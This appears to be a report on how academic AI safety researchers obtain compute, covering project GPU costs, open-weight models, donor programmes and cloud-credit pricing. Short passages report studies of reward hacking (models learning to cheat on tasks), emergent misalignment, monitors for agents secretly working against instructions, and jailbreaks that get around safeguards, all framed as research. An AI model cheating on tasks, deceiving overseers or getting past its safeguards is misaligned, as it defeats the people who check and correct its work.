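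Pretraining each model took about 15,600 H100-hours, or five days on 128 GPUs. On four H100s, one model would have taken more than five months. The compute contract for all the pretraining came to $476,000, and even this budget affected the design. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their models reached 50% accuracy on a test of hazardous biology knowledge, and spent the remaining compute on filtering experiments.

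The filtering also shows why operation counts are a poor basis for a grant application. It needed less than 1% as many operations as training a model, but it occupied 80 H100s for a day and a half. That is 2,880 GPU-hours, about 18% of the GPU-hours in a training run.

| Project | Kind of work | GPU-hours | Time on four GPUs of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment* | Probes and other measurements on small models | 2 | 30 minutes |
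| *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* | Fine-tuning | 109 | 1 day |
| *Which Loopholes Get Found?* | Reinforcement learning | 242 | 3 days |
| *Modification-Considering Value Learning* | Reinforcement learning in toy environments | 480 | 5 days |
| *EDGEGEN* | Fine-tuning and testing agents | 900 | 9 days |
| *SimHack* | Reinforcement learning, 325 runs | 9,000 | 94 days |
| *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* | Fine-tuning, about 10,000 runs | 12,000 | 125 days |
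| O'Brien and colleagues | Pretraining one model | 15,600 | 163 days |

Only the last three projects in the table exceed 2,900 GPU-hours, but the table can't include projects that researchers avoided because of the cost. In the 2024 survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 70 to 80% of academics used GPUs for tasks like fine-tuning, inference and training small models. Only 17% did any pretraining, and their models had fewer than a billion parameters.

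### Could research agents turn a staff shortage into an API bill?

If AI agents take over programming from research staff, universities may need larger API budgets as well as more GPUs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, the clearest 2026 discussion of this, is about companies. It argues that frontier developers can speed up their research by running more copies of the best models than their competitors can. In April 2026 it described the gains so far as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected them to grow within a few years. Universities would be at the same disadvantage as smaller companies.

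Academic budgets could plausibly shift from salaries to API fees, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one project. In the prompt optimisation project, commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote, shortened and graded prompts, work that people might once have done by hand. The researchers had no exact figure for this but spent over $1,000, at least a fifth of the project's known compute costs. An agent that also designed and ran experiments would add to the API bill.

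### Does safety research need frontier models?

Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety researchers need to work on frontier models because some dangers appear only in capable models, and it gave this need as a major reason for the company's existence. A weak model can't deceive a careful overseer, for instance, so it is little use for testing whether oversight works. Some remedies also require a capable model. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, which helps only if the model reasons well.

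Others reply that researchers can learn a lot from smaller models. Many problems come from how developers train models, and small experiments are easier to control and repeat.

Emergent misalignment supports the case for running experiments on smaller models. Researchers can produce it in an hour on one GPU, and it also occurs in much larger models. In the persona-model study, fine-tuning on insecure code reduced alignment in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models, the larger of which has 397 billion parameters. A laboratory that had seen the effect only in small models would have been right to worry about these larger ones, though none of the four is a frontier model today.

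A study of reward hacking gives similar support. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) trained open-weight models on example solutions, some of which cheated. The models learned to cheat even when as few as 1% of the examples did so. Reinforcement learning then made the cheating more common and spread it to other kinds of task. The result gives developers a reason to check their training data, but it doesn't show how often frontier models cheat.

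The case for using frontier models is stronger when the study is about ability itself. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities scored about as well as the best closed models had half a year earlier. Researchers can't use that model to find out what the most capable models can do to a computer network.

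*Deep Ignorance* has a similar limitation. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt. A more capable model would probably make better use of it, so the experiment can't show how much filtering would protect a frontier model.

Not all safety research needs frontier models. Researchers can often find a problem and work out its cause in a small model. They need a model close to the frontier to learn how common or dangerous the problem is at that scale, and whether a remedy still works.

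#### How close are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models are now only three or four months behind the best public closed models in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them on a combined index of test scores. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A closed model had first reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot AI released the weights in November, and it grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

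Epoch AI used a different index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The lag also depends on the skill being tested. It was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. All these figures exclude companies' unreleased models.

Most researchers who want to study a model close to the frontier can download one, but finding a machine to run it on is harder. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. Stored at two bytes per parameter, it would fill the memory of seventy A100s, as would the original K3, but developers no longer have to store models that way. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, describes K3's weights as four-bit from the start. The files for K3 and K3.1 Pro total 1.56 terabytes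 each, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026).

Twenty A100s have enough memory for that, but vLLM's list of supported NVIDIA chips at launch started with the generation after the A100. The Center for AI Safety's 80 A100s might be unable to run K3 with vLLM, even though they have four times the memory the model needs. Eight B200s fall just short, with a little under 1.5 terabytes of memory between them. Spheron, which sells cloud computing, ran K3.1 Pro on one machine with eight B300s, a newer chip with more memory. It also notes that Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips for K3, probably with commercial use in mind.

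Fine-tuning such a model is far harder. Updating all 2.8 trillion parameters at 16 bytes each takes about 45 terabytes of memory before activations, or 560 A100s. LoRA would need much less, and a hosted service can spare researchers from finding the hardware, as Tinker did for the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model. But studying how full fine-tuning affects a model of K3's size requires a cluster that hardly any university has.

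### What more compute cannot provide

Researchers can't look inside a closed model, however many GPUs they have. In the persona-model study, OpenAI's API let the researchers change all the weights of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but not download them. They could compare the models' behavior before and after fine-tuning, but couldn't examine what had changed inside. They also had to use full fine-tuning for the GPT models and LoRA for the Qwen models, which makes it harder to tell whether a difference between the two groups comes from the models or the training method.

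Zhang and colleagues used their access to model weights to record the models' activations on the test questions before any fine-tuning on harmful data. From these activations alone, they could predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be after the fine-tuning. A developer might use a similar method to find weak points before training. Outsiders can't test it on a closed model unless the developer gives them access to its activations.

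Training data is often missing even when the weights are public. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative requires of open-source AI. If one of these models can explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, a researcher can't look up which documents, or how many, it learned this from.

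Researchers with enough compute can partly get around this by pretraining their own model on data they know. O'Brien and colleagues did so and released their models and data for others to study. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

This approach doesn't extend to models near the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a thousand times as many as the 7-billion-parameter example. At 40% of peak speed, 80 A100s would need 18 years to train it. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which it calls speculative, is eleven times as high. A university that wants to know how training on different data would have changed such a model has to persuade the developer to run the experiment.

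## Who gives compute to safety researchers, and on what terms?

Nonprofits, a British government institute and several AI companies give compute to safety researchers, nearly always with limits on its use. By December 2026 two of the best-known programmes were closed to most newcomers. The Center for AI Safety had stopped taking applications through its public form, and the UK AI Security Institute had said it was unlikely to repeat the Alignment Project that year. NVIDIA had promised far more compute than either, but had not yet chosen who would supply the machines when it announced the pledge in October.

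### A shared cluster that has shrunk

The Center for AI Safety set up its cluster because few safety researchers can buy or run the hardware they need. Steven Basart, who leads research and development there, argued for a shared cluster in *Accelerating AI Safety Research at Lower Cost in the Cloud* (2024), a case study by WEKA, which supplies the cluster's storage software. A group that wanted its own cluster might have to spend millions of dollars, find space and power on campus, and hire people to run it, so Basart thought it better to spread those costs over many researchers.

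The Center for AI Safety used to offer 256 A100s for free. It now has 80, in ten Oracle servers. The center doesn't explain the reduction on its public pages about the cluster, and the date of the reduction is uncertain. In 2024 WEKA described running its software on "an initial 10-node cluster", which could be the present 80 GPUs or the first part of the old 256.

Money is a plausible reason. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of reserving eight A100s from Amazon at about $650,000 for five years. At that rate, 256 GPUs would cost about $4.2 million a year and 80 about $1.3 million. Oracle may well charge the center a quite different price, but a nonprofit that rents its GPUs by the server can cut its bill quickly by renting fewer. The A100 is also an old chip, and the center may have preferred to spend the money elsewhere.

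According to WEKA, an average of more than 200 researchers were using the cluster in 2024, up from about 30 before the new storage system. WEKA, which was advertising its product, credits it with much of the increase, but the center was also admitting more people. With 256 GPUs, 200 users would have had an average of 1.3 each. With 80 GPUs, they would have 0.4 each, or about 0.5 if the number of users had since fallen to 150.

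That is much less than the four GPUs a typical academic can already use, so the cluster would be a poor replacement for a laboratory's own machines. It is more useful for short bursts, because users don't all run jobs at once. *SimHack* needed 9,000 A100-hours, which would take 94 days on four GPUs but about nine days on 40 of the center's, if the researchers could get that many.

The Center for AI Safety reviews projects in early February, June and October, just after the submission deadlines for the field's three largest conferences. It expects high demand in the weeks before each deadline, when users may be unable to reserve GPUs in advance. The scheduling software then gives priority to small jobs.

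Researchers can request access for four or eight months, which is one or two review periods. An extension depends on the new proposal and on what the team has already produced with the cluster. The lead researcher can add up to four collaborators without further staff approval. People on training programmes and others early in their careers usually get access only to certain machines.

#### The rule against capabilities work

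The center doesn't allow work that improves a model's general capabilities, such as reasoning or accuracy on ordinary tasks. It also excludes work that makes a model safer only by making it more capable. A student could use the cluster to train a model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training, but not to improve the model's reasoning in the hope that it would make fewer dangerous mistakes.

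Research by the Center for AI Safety helps explain this rule. *AISN #45* (2024), the center's review of the year, describes a paper arguing that scores on many safety benchmarks mostly track general capabilities. If that is right, some of what researchers call safety progress will happen anyway as companies build better models. A charity with 80 GPUs has little reason to pay for that work, and funding it could also speed up the development of systems the charity considers dangerous.

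But the line is hard to draw, because a tool for understanding a model's internals might help one person find deception and another make the model more accurate. The center has staff approve each project in advance, so much depends on their judgement. They have been fairly generous about what counts as safety, supporting projects as far from alignment as new ways of detecting Android malware.

#### Can anyone still apply?

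Most outside researchers probably can't get access to the Center for AI Safety's compute cluster. The center says in *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* that the form is closed, and that it had already reserved the cluster mainly for professors because capacity was limited. On its page about the cluster, it says it takes new outside applicants only if they have a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Both pages still mention 256 GPUs, which seems to be outdated, so other details may be too.

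The cluster is still running, and the center was promoting it on its home page in November 2026. A doctoral student without a Schmidt grant might have the best chance of getting access by collaborating on a project the center has already approved.

### Grants that include compute

The Alignment Project offers compute as part of a larger award. It started in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and by February 2026 new backers had brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. That month, the UK AI Security Institute announced the first 60 projects, chosen from about 800 applications. The average award was about £450,000.

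The AWS credits are worth up to £5 million, or about £83,000 per project if the institute shared them equally. Theoretical projects need hardly any, which leaves more for the others. The institute decides case by case how much each project gets in cash and how much in credits.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* sets out the terms of this first round. Universities, start-ups, nonprofits and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply, subject to background checks. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full proposal with help from a "research sponsor", an expert who had no vote on the panel that judged it. Most projects were to last between six months and two years.

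The institute judged proposals on their relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and on whether the team could deliver with the resources it asked for. Originality meant going "beyond incremental improvements", so a proposal to repeat an expensive experiment would presumably have scored badly on it, although many results in the field rest on one or two training runs. Each funder in the coalition could also score applications by its own criteria, so a company that gave money could influence who received it.

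The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, once the researchers have reported on agreed milestones. This can make cash less convenient than credits. A team that rents GPUs for £20,000 in March has to pay the cloud company before the institute pays the team. A university can usually wait for the money, but two independent researchers might not be able to. The institute will consider one payment in advance in exceptional cases. Credits avoid this problem, at least for computing, because the researchers never receive a bill.

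Each team submits a report at the end, and the institute checks whether the team did what it agreed to. The standard contract is not negotiable.

The UK AI Security Institute called this "round 1" but has not run a second round so far. It says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

Schmidt Sciences also combines money with compute. Its first safety programme had $10 million for 27 projects, and also offered them time on the Center for AI Safety's cluster and access to OpenAI's API. Its 2026 call invited proposals lasting one to three years in two funding ranges, up to $1 million and $1 million to $5 million or more, and said it was most interested in ambitious projects in the higher range. Applicants could ask for money to buy compute or for time on Schmidt Sciences' own machines, subject to availability.

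That choice matters to researchers who already have a good deal with a cloud company, or whose code runs only on a particular kind of chip. In guidance from September, Schmidt Sciences (2026) encourages grantees who buy compute to consider the seller's energy and water use, its human rights record and how openly it reports on them, but doesn't forbid buying from a company that does poorly.

Leading AI companies also give cash grants for safety research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up the AI Safety Fund with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. In one round, the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees. The average grant was about $450,000, somewhat less than the Alignment Project's £450,000. One grantee, Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect agents that secretly work against their instructions, according to the Forum's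 *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

#### Compute in a shared office

The Foresight Institute, a US nonprofit that supports science and technology, offers compute at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. Its grants usually range from $30,000 to $100,000, and applicants can also ask for office space. The institute strongly prefers people who will work at a hub regularly or come for concentrated periods. It considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases, so the programme is little use to students who can't leave their universities.

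The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* is only partly about safety. It invites projects on independent assessment of AI risks and on cooperation between people and AI systems, but also on nanotechnology and whole-brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain's workings into a computer. Applicants have to show how AI will carry out most of the project's work. They must also promise results within one to three years, because the institute thinks human-level AI may arrive soon.

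Through one strand of the call, the institute wants to fund computers owned by individuals or communities, because it worries that a few organisations will come to control most of the world's AI hardware. The latest call closed on 31 October 2026. Reviews take about three months, so applicants should hear around the end of January.

### Credits and fellowships from AI developers

In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its hosted training service. The grants are for research on open-weight models. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists topics the company finds promising, but the company invites anyone whose safety project would go faster with more Tinker credits to get in touch.

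Several of the topics continue work described earlier. The company wants to know whether classifiers can find dangerous material in training data without removing a lot of harmless science, the problem O'Brien and colleagues worked on. It asks when emergent misalignment arises and whether ordinary fine-tuning could cause it by accident. It also wants early warning signs of reward hacking.

Another suggestion is to fine-tune a model on defensive computer security, such as finding and repairing flaws, and measure how much better it becomes at attacking. Thinking Machines Lab suspects that some skills help defenders more than attackers. Testing this properly takes at least two sets of measurements for every training run, and researchers would have to check that any gap survives further fine-tuning by an attacker.

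A $50,000 grant is substantial for this kind of work. The reward hacking project spent about $4,000 on Tinker, so one grant could pay for a dozen projects of that size. But a researcher can't spend the credits on a postdoc's salary or on pretraining a model from scratch elsewhere.

Anthropic offers much more support to the few people it selects as fellows. It pays each fellow $3,850 a week for four months and provides about $15,000 of compute a month (Almeida, 2026). The compute totals about $60,000 over the fellowship, nearly as much as the stipend. Fellows also get a mentor from Anthropic's research staff. The hiring managers interviewed by MATS Research would probably value this mentorship more than the compute. Fellows work on topics including AI control, interpretability and model welfare, and Anthropic expects each of them to produce publishable work by the end. It planned to start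 two groups in 2026, in May and July.

A fellowship doesn't much help a professor who wants compute for an existing lab. For smaller needs, OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken applications for API credits.

Google has supported outside safety research through joint programmes. It has paid into the AI Safety Fund and joined a call for research on how AI agents belonging to different people or companies interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm Google.org, Schmidt Sciences and a British government research agency among the call's funders.

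### NVIDIA's $250 million pledge

On 14 October 2026, NVIDIA promised British safety researchers $50 million worth of compute a year for five years. Each year's compute would be worth more than the first round of the Alignment Project. The pledge is for research on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and it came after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed cases of agents misbehaving.

Researchers will get their compute from British members of NVIDIA's cloud partner network, which are companies that rent out NVIDIA chips, on machines in Britain. NVIDIA will not give cash or build its own cluster for them. At the time of the announcement, NVIDIA had not yet chosen the partners, designed the system or agreed the commercial terms, according to *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026).

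Most of the compute is for the wider British safety community. A share will go to Imperial College London and to two university-led laboratories, BOLD at Oxford and SOFAIR at University College London. Dina says the research covers secure agents, the security of open models and defences against threats. Imperial will work on safety engineering and robotics.

The researchers will use two NVIDIA products. OpenShell is a runtime, the software environment in which an agent operates, and Sentry is a reference design, a template for other companies to build from. Both are reasonable to study if businesses will use them. It is less clear what happens to a researcher who thinks a competitor's runtime is safer or wants to compare several.

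It is also unclear how much compute $250 million will buy, because NVIDIA put a value on the donation before agreeing prices with anyone. At a hypothetical $2 per GPU-hour, $50 million pays for 25 million GPU-hours, or about 2,850 GPUs running all year. At $5, it pays for about 1,140 GPUs. That is still 14 times as many as the Center for AI Safety's cluster has, and the chips would probably be newer. But if NVIDIA values the hours at a list price that hardly any customer pays, researchers will get much less compute than the same amount in cash would buy.

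The next reports added little about the terms. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) said a day later that the cloud partners still had not been named. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026), published in Imperial's student newspaper on 22 October, reported that the college had given no details of which projects or departments would benefit. Imperial may not have known yet, since a week is a short time to plan five years of research. Researchers elsewhere in Britain still couldn't tell from these reports how to apply.

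### The programmes compared

| Programme | What it offers | Who it is for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety cluster | Time on 80 A100s | Safety researchers, mainly professors | Public form closed; possibly open to Schmidt grantees |
| Schmidt Sciences | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and more; money for compute or time on its own machines | Projects on risks from frontier AI | Held a call in 2026 |
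| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million, with cloud and API credits | Research teams worldwide | Closed; repeat unlikely in 2026 |
| AI Safety Fund | Cash, about $450,000 on average in one round | Projects on topics the fund chooses | Has awarded several calls |
| Foresight Institute hubs | Usually $30,000 to $100,000, with compute and office space | People who will work in San Francisco or Berlin | Reviewing applications |
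| Thinking Machines Lab grants | Up to $50,000 in Tinker credits | Safety research on open-weight models | Launched in August 2026 |
| Anthropic fellowship | About $15,000 of compute a month, with a stipend and a mentor | Individuals, for four months | Planned two groups for 2026 |
| NVIDIA pledge | $50 million of compute a year for five years | British research on agent safety | Announced in October 2026 with terms still to agree |

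### What donors want and what they gain

Donors generally say they want AI to be safer, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. Many also sell something researchers will use, or expect safer AI to be good for business.

When the British government launched the Alignment Project, it called lack of trust one of the largest barriers to AI adoption and said that solving alignment would help Britain stay competitive (*AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*). John Davies of AWS also spoke of trust, and of letting researchers stress-test models. AWS rents computing to companies that use AI, so it would gain from both. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, mentioned only the urgency of understanding how AI systems work.

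A cloud company can gain future customers by giving credits instead of cash, because students learn its tools and write their code for its machines, and some will later work for companies that choose a cloud provider. The credits may also cost the company much less than their face value. If it charges $3 per GPU-hour and spends 50 cents on electricity and other expenses to run a GPU that would otherwise be idle, $50,000 in credits costs it about $8,300. If every GPU is busy and it has to turn away paying customers, the credits cost it the full $50,000 in lost revenue.

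The research could be as valuable to Thinking Machines Lab as new customers. The lab had just released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, and the main safety objection to releasing a model's weights is that anyone can then remove its safeguards. Several of the lab's suggested topics are about preventing this or measuring how dangerous it is. A good result would make it easier to justify releasing the next model. The lab also asks for negative results, including proofs that lasting safeguards are impossible, even though these would be awkward for it.

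Anthropic and OpenAI can also use alignment research to improve their models, but their competitors can read the same papers, which weakens the commercial motive for supporting it. If an academic publishes a better defence against jailbreaks, Google can use it too. A fellowship gives Anthropic a more exclusive advantage, because it can work with promising researchers for four months before deciding whether to offer them a job.

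Nonprofits also ask for something in return. Researchers who use the Center for AI Safety's cluster agree to let the center feature their work on its website, and the center asks them to acknowledge it in their papers with a standard sentence. In its review of 2024, the center reported having supported about 350 researchers, shortly before asking readers for donations. WEKA also got a case study from the cluster, in which the center's staff praise WEKA's software.

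Some people also have ties to several of these donors. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, advises the Alignment Project and sits on the board of OpenAI, which helps fund the project. He has also received a Schmidt Sciences grant under the programme that came with access to OpenAI's API, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. These overlaps arise partly because the field is small and the obvious experts are in demand everywhere. In 2023 Kolter helped show how to get around ChatGPT's safeguards, so he had been willing to do work that OpenAI might not like.

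NVIDIA has the most obvious commercial interest in its pledge. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AI capability and safety must advance together", as The News International reported in *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). Companies that want more capable models buy more of NVIDIA's chips, and NVIDIA would also profit from safer agents if businesses then used more of them. If British researchers find a flaw in OpenShell, NVIDIA will have had its product tested for little more than the cost of the compute.

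The pledge also helps NVIDIA's customers. In September 2025, NVIDIA announced that it was working with CoreWeave, Microsoft and Nscale to build AI data centres in Britain by the end of 2026 (NVIDIA, 2025). CoreWeave and Nscale rent out NVIDIA chips. Nobody has said whether either will supply the donated compute. Whichever partners do will presumably receive payment from NVIDIA, or at least gain users, which may give them reason to buy more of its chips.

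Politics and competition probably affected the timing. Dina points out that NVIDIA's rival AMD had promised up to £2 billion of investment in Britain in June, when NVIDIA promised nothing. Huang was touring Europe that week and had spoken in Paris of $2 billion in European investments. Five days before its smaller British pledge, which British ministers welcomed warmly, NVIDIA had promised $1 billion over five years to American science.

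The GPUs are still useful to a team that needs them. Most AI researchers already work on NVIDIA chips, so a team that would have rented them anyway loses little by getting them from one of NVIDIA's partners, if the valuation is fair. A team that mainly lacks an engineer or an experienced supervisor might do more with a much smaller cash grant.

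## How much research does a cloud credit buy?

A $50,000 cloud credit may buy only as much research as $30,000 in cash, because the cloud company sets the price of a GPU-hour and part of the balance usually goes to other services or expires unspent.

With round figures, $50,000 at $4 per GPU-hour buys 12,500 hours. If a rival company charges $2 for the same chip, those hours would cost $25,000 in cash. But nobody gets 12,500 hours of results:

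usable hours = (award − other charges − unspent balance) ÷ price per GPU-hour × share of hours that produce results

Suppose $5,000 of a $50,000 credit goes to storage and other services, and another $5,000 expires. The remaining $40,000 buys 10,000 hours of compute at $4 an hour. If bugs, idle machines and failed runs waste a fifth of those hours, 8,000 are left. A researcher paying cash would also lose hours to bugs, but she could buy 10,000 hours from a rival provider at $2 an hour, for $20,000 plus storage.

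### From application to expiry

Applicants have to guess prices months in advance. An example in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* shows that reserving H100s in Ohio cost $3.93 per GPU-hour in March 2025. By the summer of 2026 the price was $5.19, with another revision due in October. Someone who budgeted at the old price would have got 24% fewer hours than planned. A negotiated discount doesn't help much, as InfoQ (2026) points out, because it is usually a percentage of a list price that can rise. Prices can also fall. In June 2025 AWS cut its prices for unreserved H100 machines by up to 45%, according to its *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025).

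A researcher who wins an award then sets up an account and requests a quota, which caps how many chips the account can use at once. New accounts often start with a quota of zero for the best GPUs. Obscure limits can also stop a project. According to Awesome Skills' *TRC TPU all-in-one (AI-delegated edition)*, a user guide to Google's free chips, a project gets only eight external network addresses per region by default, so a request for a group of 64 chips fails because it needs sixteen.

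Even a generous quota doesn't guarantee that any chips are available. In November 2026, Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that only 30% of H100 listings in providers' catalogues were marked as available, and only 15% of listings for the newer B200. Some of the others had an unknown stock status, so the real shares may be higher. Earlier that year, SemiAnalysis asked providers for 64 H100s or H200s, and half of them had completely sold out, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*. A researcher with cash could try another company, but one with credits has to wait while the expiry date gets closer.

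Reserving chips in advance is one way round this. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ complained that it was "really the only way" to get certain AWS machines. AWS's reserved price for H100s is $5.19, lower than the on-demand price of $6.88 that Spheron checked in October, so the user's other complaint, that AWS charges more than it advertises, doesn't hold for H100s. But AWS takes payment up front for every reserved hour, including any the researcher doesn't use, and her credits may not cover an up-front fee.

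Storage costs money even when no GPU is running. According to the *Overview* for Terra, a biomedical research platform on Google Cloud, storage charges build up daily, and a project may also have to pay when someone downloads its files to another region. The activations from one layer of a 70-billion-parameter model can fill 16 terabytes. Keenable puts Microsoft's charge for moving data out of its cloud at about 8.7 cents per gigabyte, so copying those activations to a university would cost about $1,400.

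Debugging can waste much more than that. A machine with eight H100s costs $55.04 an hour on demand, according to Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price*. A student who leaves one running from Friday evening to Monday morning loses about $3,300. It would be better to debug on a single H100, which both AWS and Google rent out.

A cheaper chip doesn't necessarily make the main runs cheaper. AWS charges $2.21 to reserve an A100 with 80 gigabytes, less than half its price for an H100. But Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training a model with a billion parameters would take 8 days on four H100s and 18 days on four A100s, so the two runs would cost almost the same at AWS's prices. The A100 is the better buy for work that doesn't keep a chip busy, such as running probes on a small model.

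Holori lists a one-year plan that cuts the price of the eight-GPU machine by 37%, but a year at that rate costs about $304,000, six times the whole award. A more realistic option is to rent a machine that the provider can take back at any time. Sarı found a typical discount of 46% for this arrangement on a group of chips that includes the A100 and H100. Even if interruptions wasted a fifth of the hours, each useful hour would cost a third less than at full price. The researcher has to save her progress regularly, and the method suits hundreds of short runs better than one long one.

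Finally, the credits expire. Reviewers often ask for another experiment months after a group submits a paper, and if the credits have expired by then, the group has to find cash to run it. The provider may also charge for any storage the group forgot to delete.

### An example with published prices

IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found that H100 prices in July ranged from under $1.50 to over $12 per GPU-hour for functionally identical chips. Its figure for Google is the on-demand list price. Google also sells cheaper time to customers with flexible start times, at the rate listed in Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing*.

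| How the researcher rents an H100 | Price per hour | GPU-hours for $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Google, on demand (July 2026) | $11.06 | 4,500 |
| AWS, on demand (October 2026) | $6.88 | 7,300 |
| AWS, reserved, most US regions (summer 2026) | $5.19 | 9,600 |
| Google, flexible start (autumn 2026) | $4.79 | 10,400 |
| Sarı's on-demand median across providers (November 2026) | $3.92 | 12,800 |
| Spheron, on demand (November 2026) | $2.98 | 16,800 |

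The cheapest offers may come with slower connections between machines or less help when something breaks, so an hour of compute isn't quite the same from one offer to another.

Suppose a doctoral student wins $50,000 in AWS credits and reserves H100s at $5.19 per GPU-hour. She stores 16 terabytes for six months, at a hypothetical 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, and copies the data out once at about Microsoft's transfer rate. Storage and transfer together cost $3,600. Another $4,400 in credits expires, and bugs, failed runs and idle reserved time waste a quarter of her GPU-hours.

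($50,000 − $3,600 − $4,400) ÷ $5.19 × 75% ≈ 6,070 usable hours

Each useful hour has cost more than $8 of the award. She could probably repeat the *SimHack* experiments, which took 9,000 hours on slower A100s, but not the pretraining of even one *Deep Ignorance* model, which took 15,600 H100-hours.

To do the same research with cash, she would have to buy about 8,090 GPU-hours, including the wasted ones. With the same storage and copying charges, the total would be about $28,000 at Spheron's price and $35,000 at the median price.

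### Why donors can quote a higher figure

The donor would still call this a $50,000 award. Some customers do pay list prices, so the figure isn't false, but it can be well above both what the credits cost the donor and what they are worth to the researcher.

Even when paying customers want the GPUs, the donor may give up much less than the list price, because large customers rent H100s for less on long contracts. SemiAnalysis put one-year contracts at $2.35 per GPU-hour in March 2026. At that rate, the student's 8,090 hours would have earned AWS about $19,000. If the GPUs would otherwise have been idle, those hours would cost AWS only about $1,200 in electricity, assuming 15 cents per GPU-hour.

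The gap is so wide because building and equipping a data centre accounts for most of its cost. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) estimates that a very large site costs $9 to $11 billion a year, of which electricity, maintenance and other running costs make up only $2 to $2.5 billion. The owner pays the rest whether or not anyone uses the machines. But idle GPUs were hard to find in 2026, so a donor that year probably gave up revenue.

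Unspent credits cost the donor almost nothing, but they count in full towards the announced total. Even $28,000 may overstate what the award is worth to the student, because if she had that much in cash, she might spend half of it on a programmer.

### Google's free chips and the bill that comes with them

The clearest example of a small uncovered cost comes from Google's TPU Research Cloud, which lends researchers tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips. In a LessWrong discussion probably from 2022, *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, one commenter argued that much of this free capacity went unused because Google didn't pay for the other cloud services researchers needed. The commenter wrote that those services cost less than $500 a month, but many people couldn't find that money even to get more than $50,000 a month of TPU time.

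According to Google's *FAQ*, the TPUs are free, but participants still pay for storage and for the small machines that control the chips, which Google calls "generally minimal" costs. Google grants the chips only temporarily, and they don't work with Vertex, its managed service for AI projects. Participants must publish or otherwise share their research, send Google detailed feedback and follow its AI principles. The programme has thousands of chips, according to Google's *TPU Research Cloud*.

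The commenter gave no source for either dollar figure, but both are plausible. Google's flexible-start price for a v6e, a recent TPU, is $1.35 per chip-hour. Running 64 of them for a month would cost about $63,000, though 64 of the cheaper v5e chips would cost only $28,000. Google can take many of the free TPUs back without warning, so they are worth less than these prices. For the other figure, ten terabytes of storage at 2.3 cents per gigabyte costs $230 a month, and a small control machine might add $70.

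Larger projects can easily exceed $500. *Lessons from Two Years of TPU Training in Academia* (Tong and Zheng, 2026) reports that the disks that work with v6 TPUs cost four times as much as normal ones. Cheaper storage is available, but Google charges each time a program reads or writes a file, so a dataset of a million small images can be expensive to use.

It is less certain that these bills explain why chips went unused, because the commenter didn't say how many people had turned down an offer. The software is another good reason to decline. Most academic code is written for NVIDIA chips, and on a TPU it can fail silently or run extremely slowly. Tong and Zheng spent thousands of hours over two years debugging and tuning. Their software had to recompile the model whenever the input size changed, and their examples contained different numbers of images. They added blank images to make every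 example the same size, which cut each training step from minutes to milliseconds.

At a hypothetical $40 an hour, 2,000 of those hours would be worth $80,000. That is a reasonable price for two years of chips worth tens of thousands of dollars a month, and Tong and Zheng say the research would otherwise have been impossible. It would be a bad deal for a student with one three-month project. In January 2026, AI models could already manage TPU machines well but wrote unreliable code for them. They have improved a lot since, so the labour cost is probably falling.

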